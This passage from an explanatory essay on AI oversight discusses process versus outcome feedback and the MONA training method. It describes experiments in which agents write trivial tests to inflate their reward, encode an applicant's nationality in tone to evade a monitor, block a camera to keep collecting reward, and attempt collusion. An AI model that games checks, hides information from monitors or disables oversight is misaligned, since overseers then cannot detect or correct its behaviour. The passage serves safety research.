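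Outcome feedback was enough to reduce wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or a good approximation of it, helped reduce trace error. The paper recommends outcome feedback where the result can be tested completely and reliably, and step-by-step feedback elsewhere. School arithmetic seems to meet that condition only if the reasoning doesn't matter.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) took step-by-step feedback further by using human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. These labels are expensive, which is one reason Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier on final answers instead. Pandit and colleagues' annotators found that even marking steps right or wrong is slow on hard problems.

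In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for all later rewards. So even if an overseer scores every step, a model can still learn an early step because it makes later rewards easier to get.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action to maximize the sum of this reward and all future ones. A MONA agent maximizes only

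immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still pursue long plans, but it learns them from what the overseer considers a good idea rather than from what turned out to pay.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three environments where an agent can gain by setting something up early and exploiting it later. They used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, so the two methods differed only in how they assigned credit.

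In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned more reward when the program passed more of the tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and this score counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The totals are 0.7 and 1.1, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests affects only the 0.1, which is the same for both kinds.

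The results matched this. The ordinary agent learned to write simple tests that were easy to satisfy. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because otherwise it had little left to learn. They think this may have affected its training in subtle ways.

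The loan test is more relevant to chains of thought. A Gemini model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent soon scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It never mentioned nationality, but hid the information in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote an approving summary. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same margin as worrying. The MONA agent made about as many right decisions as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

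Both of those summaries are ordinary English that a bank clerk might have written, and a reader would notice a problem only if they saw the two side by side. The code consists of ordinary sentences, as in Lazaridou and colleagues' guessing game, so a reward for legibility would not remove it.

The monitor didn't cause the agent to hide the code, either. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

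In the third environment, a simple simulated agent had to push a box into a hole, with a reward of 1 per box and a penalty of 0.01 per move. A camera ended the task after one box. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. The further ahead the training counted rewards, the more likely the agent was to learn this trick. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the training had to count rewards further ahead for the agent to do the intended task well, but there was usually some distance at which it did so without learning the trick.

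A fourth environment, a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The two bidders could have earned more by colluding, and Farquhar and colleagues expected them to learn to do so under ordinary training. The bidders tried several ways of signaling to each other but never settled on one, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Where MONA stops working

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and approval was based on the quality of that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because tone affected the frozen copy's decisions. An overseer who delegates to better forecasters runs a similar risk, because the forecasters may notice that a summary will lead to profitable decisions and recommend approval without explaining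 why.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside one step. In the programming test, the agent could still write a program that recognized the expected inputs and printed the expected outputs. In both language tests, a step was a whole reply, so any reasoning inside it could develop in whatever way earned the reply approval. To correct a chain of thought this way, a developer would have to treat each line or paragraph as a step and stop later rewards from reaching earlier steps. An overseer could then penalize 194 as soon as it appeared, and approve a recheck at 19.75 seats without waiting to see whether it found the missing ten.

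Such a model can make fewer mistakes than the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an ideal case in which the approval for a step equals the expected result if an expert took over after it. Suppose experts write 204 in 99 cases out of 100 and 194 in the other, and they finish the hall problem correctly 97% of the time from 204 and 50% of the time from 194. A perfect imitator would write 194 once in 100 attempts, while the MONA agent would always write 204 because experts succeed more often from there. In general, the agent's expected result is at least as good as the expert's. But a real overseer has to notice the mistake when judging the line and estimate its consequences roughly correctly.

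The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good step that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training found it because winning at Go is a perfect test of success. With MONA, the move would probably have earned no approval. They give no general figure for the loss, and they don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think it is enough to monitor for tricks and fix them as they appear.

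### Approving a step and thinking of it

Training for approval works because people can judge work they couldn't produce themselves. The safest overseer that Farquhar and colleagues list approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect this to be too restrictive and usually prefer an overseer who asks whether the step will be useful to the agent, because evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out.

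But this difference also means that a model trained for approval can stop imitating people. Suppose people write a certain clever step once in 10,000 attempts, and reviewers approve it 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the usual step. If approval is the reward and the KL penalty has a β of 0.005, the optimal model writes the clever step 69% of the time. At a β of 0.001, it almost always writes the clever step, which reviewers usually approve but people hardly ever write.

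The clever step may be better, which is fine, or it may be flawed but persuasive to reviewers. Their approval rates look the same in either case. The sneaky prover shows that training can find flawed but persuasive steps, at least when it is designed to find them. Averaging over more reviewers would reduce the noise in their verdicts, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

Training for approval therefore affects the two arguments for imitation safety differently. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on behavior that is hard to distinguish from a person's, and nothing in training for approval keeps a model that close. An adversarial judge would give the clever step a low score because people rarely write it, but a reviewer may like it more for the same reason. Christiano's version requires steps that people would rate highly, joined in ways they understand. MONA comes much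 closer to meeting that requirement because it also removes the pressure to choose a step for consequences the overseer doesn't know about. A prover-verifier game keeps that pressure because it still rewards the final answer.

Approval also applies only to what the model writes, and a model can write an acceptable line for reasons that don't appear in the text, as the loan agent did.

Developers could measure how far rewarding approved steps has moved a model from human reasoning. They would take prefixes from the model's chains of thought, ask some people to write the next step, and ask others to rate the model's next step. If the raters approve many steps that the writers almost never produce, the raters' approval is no longer evidence that the model thinks as people do.
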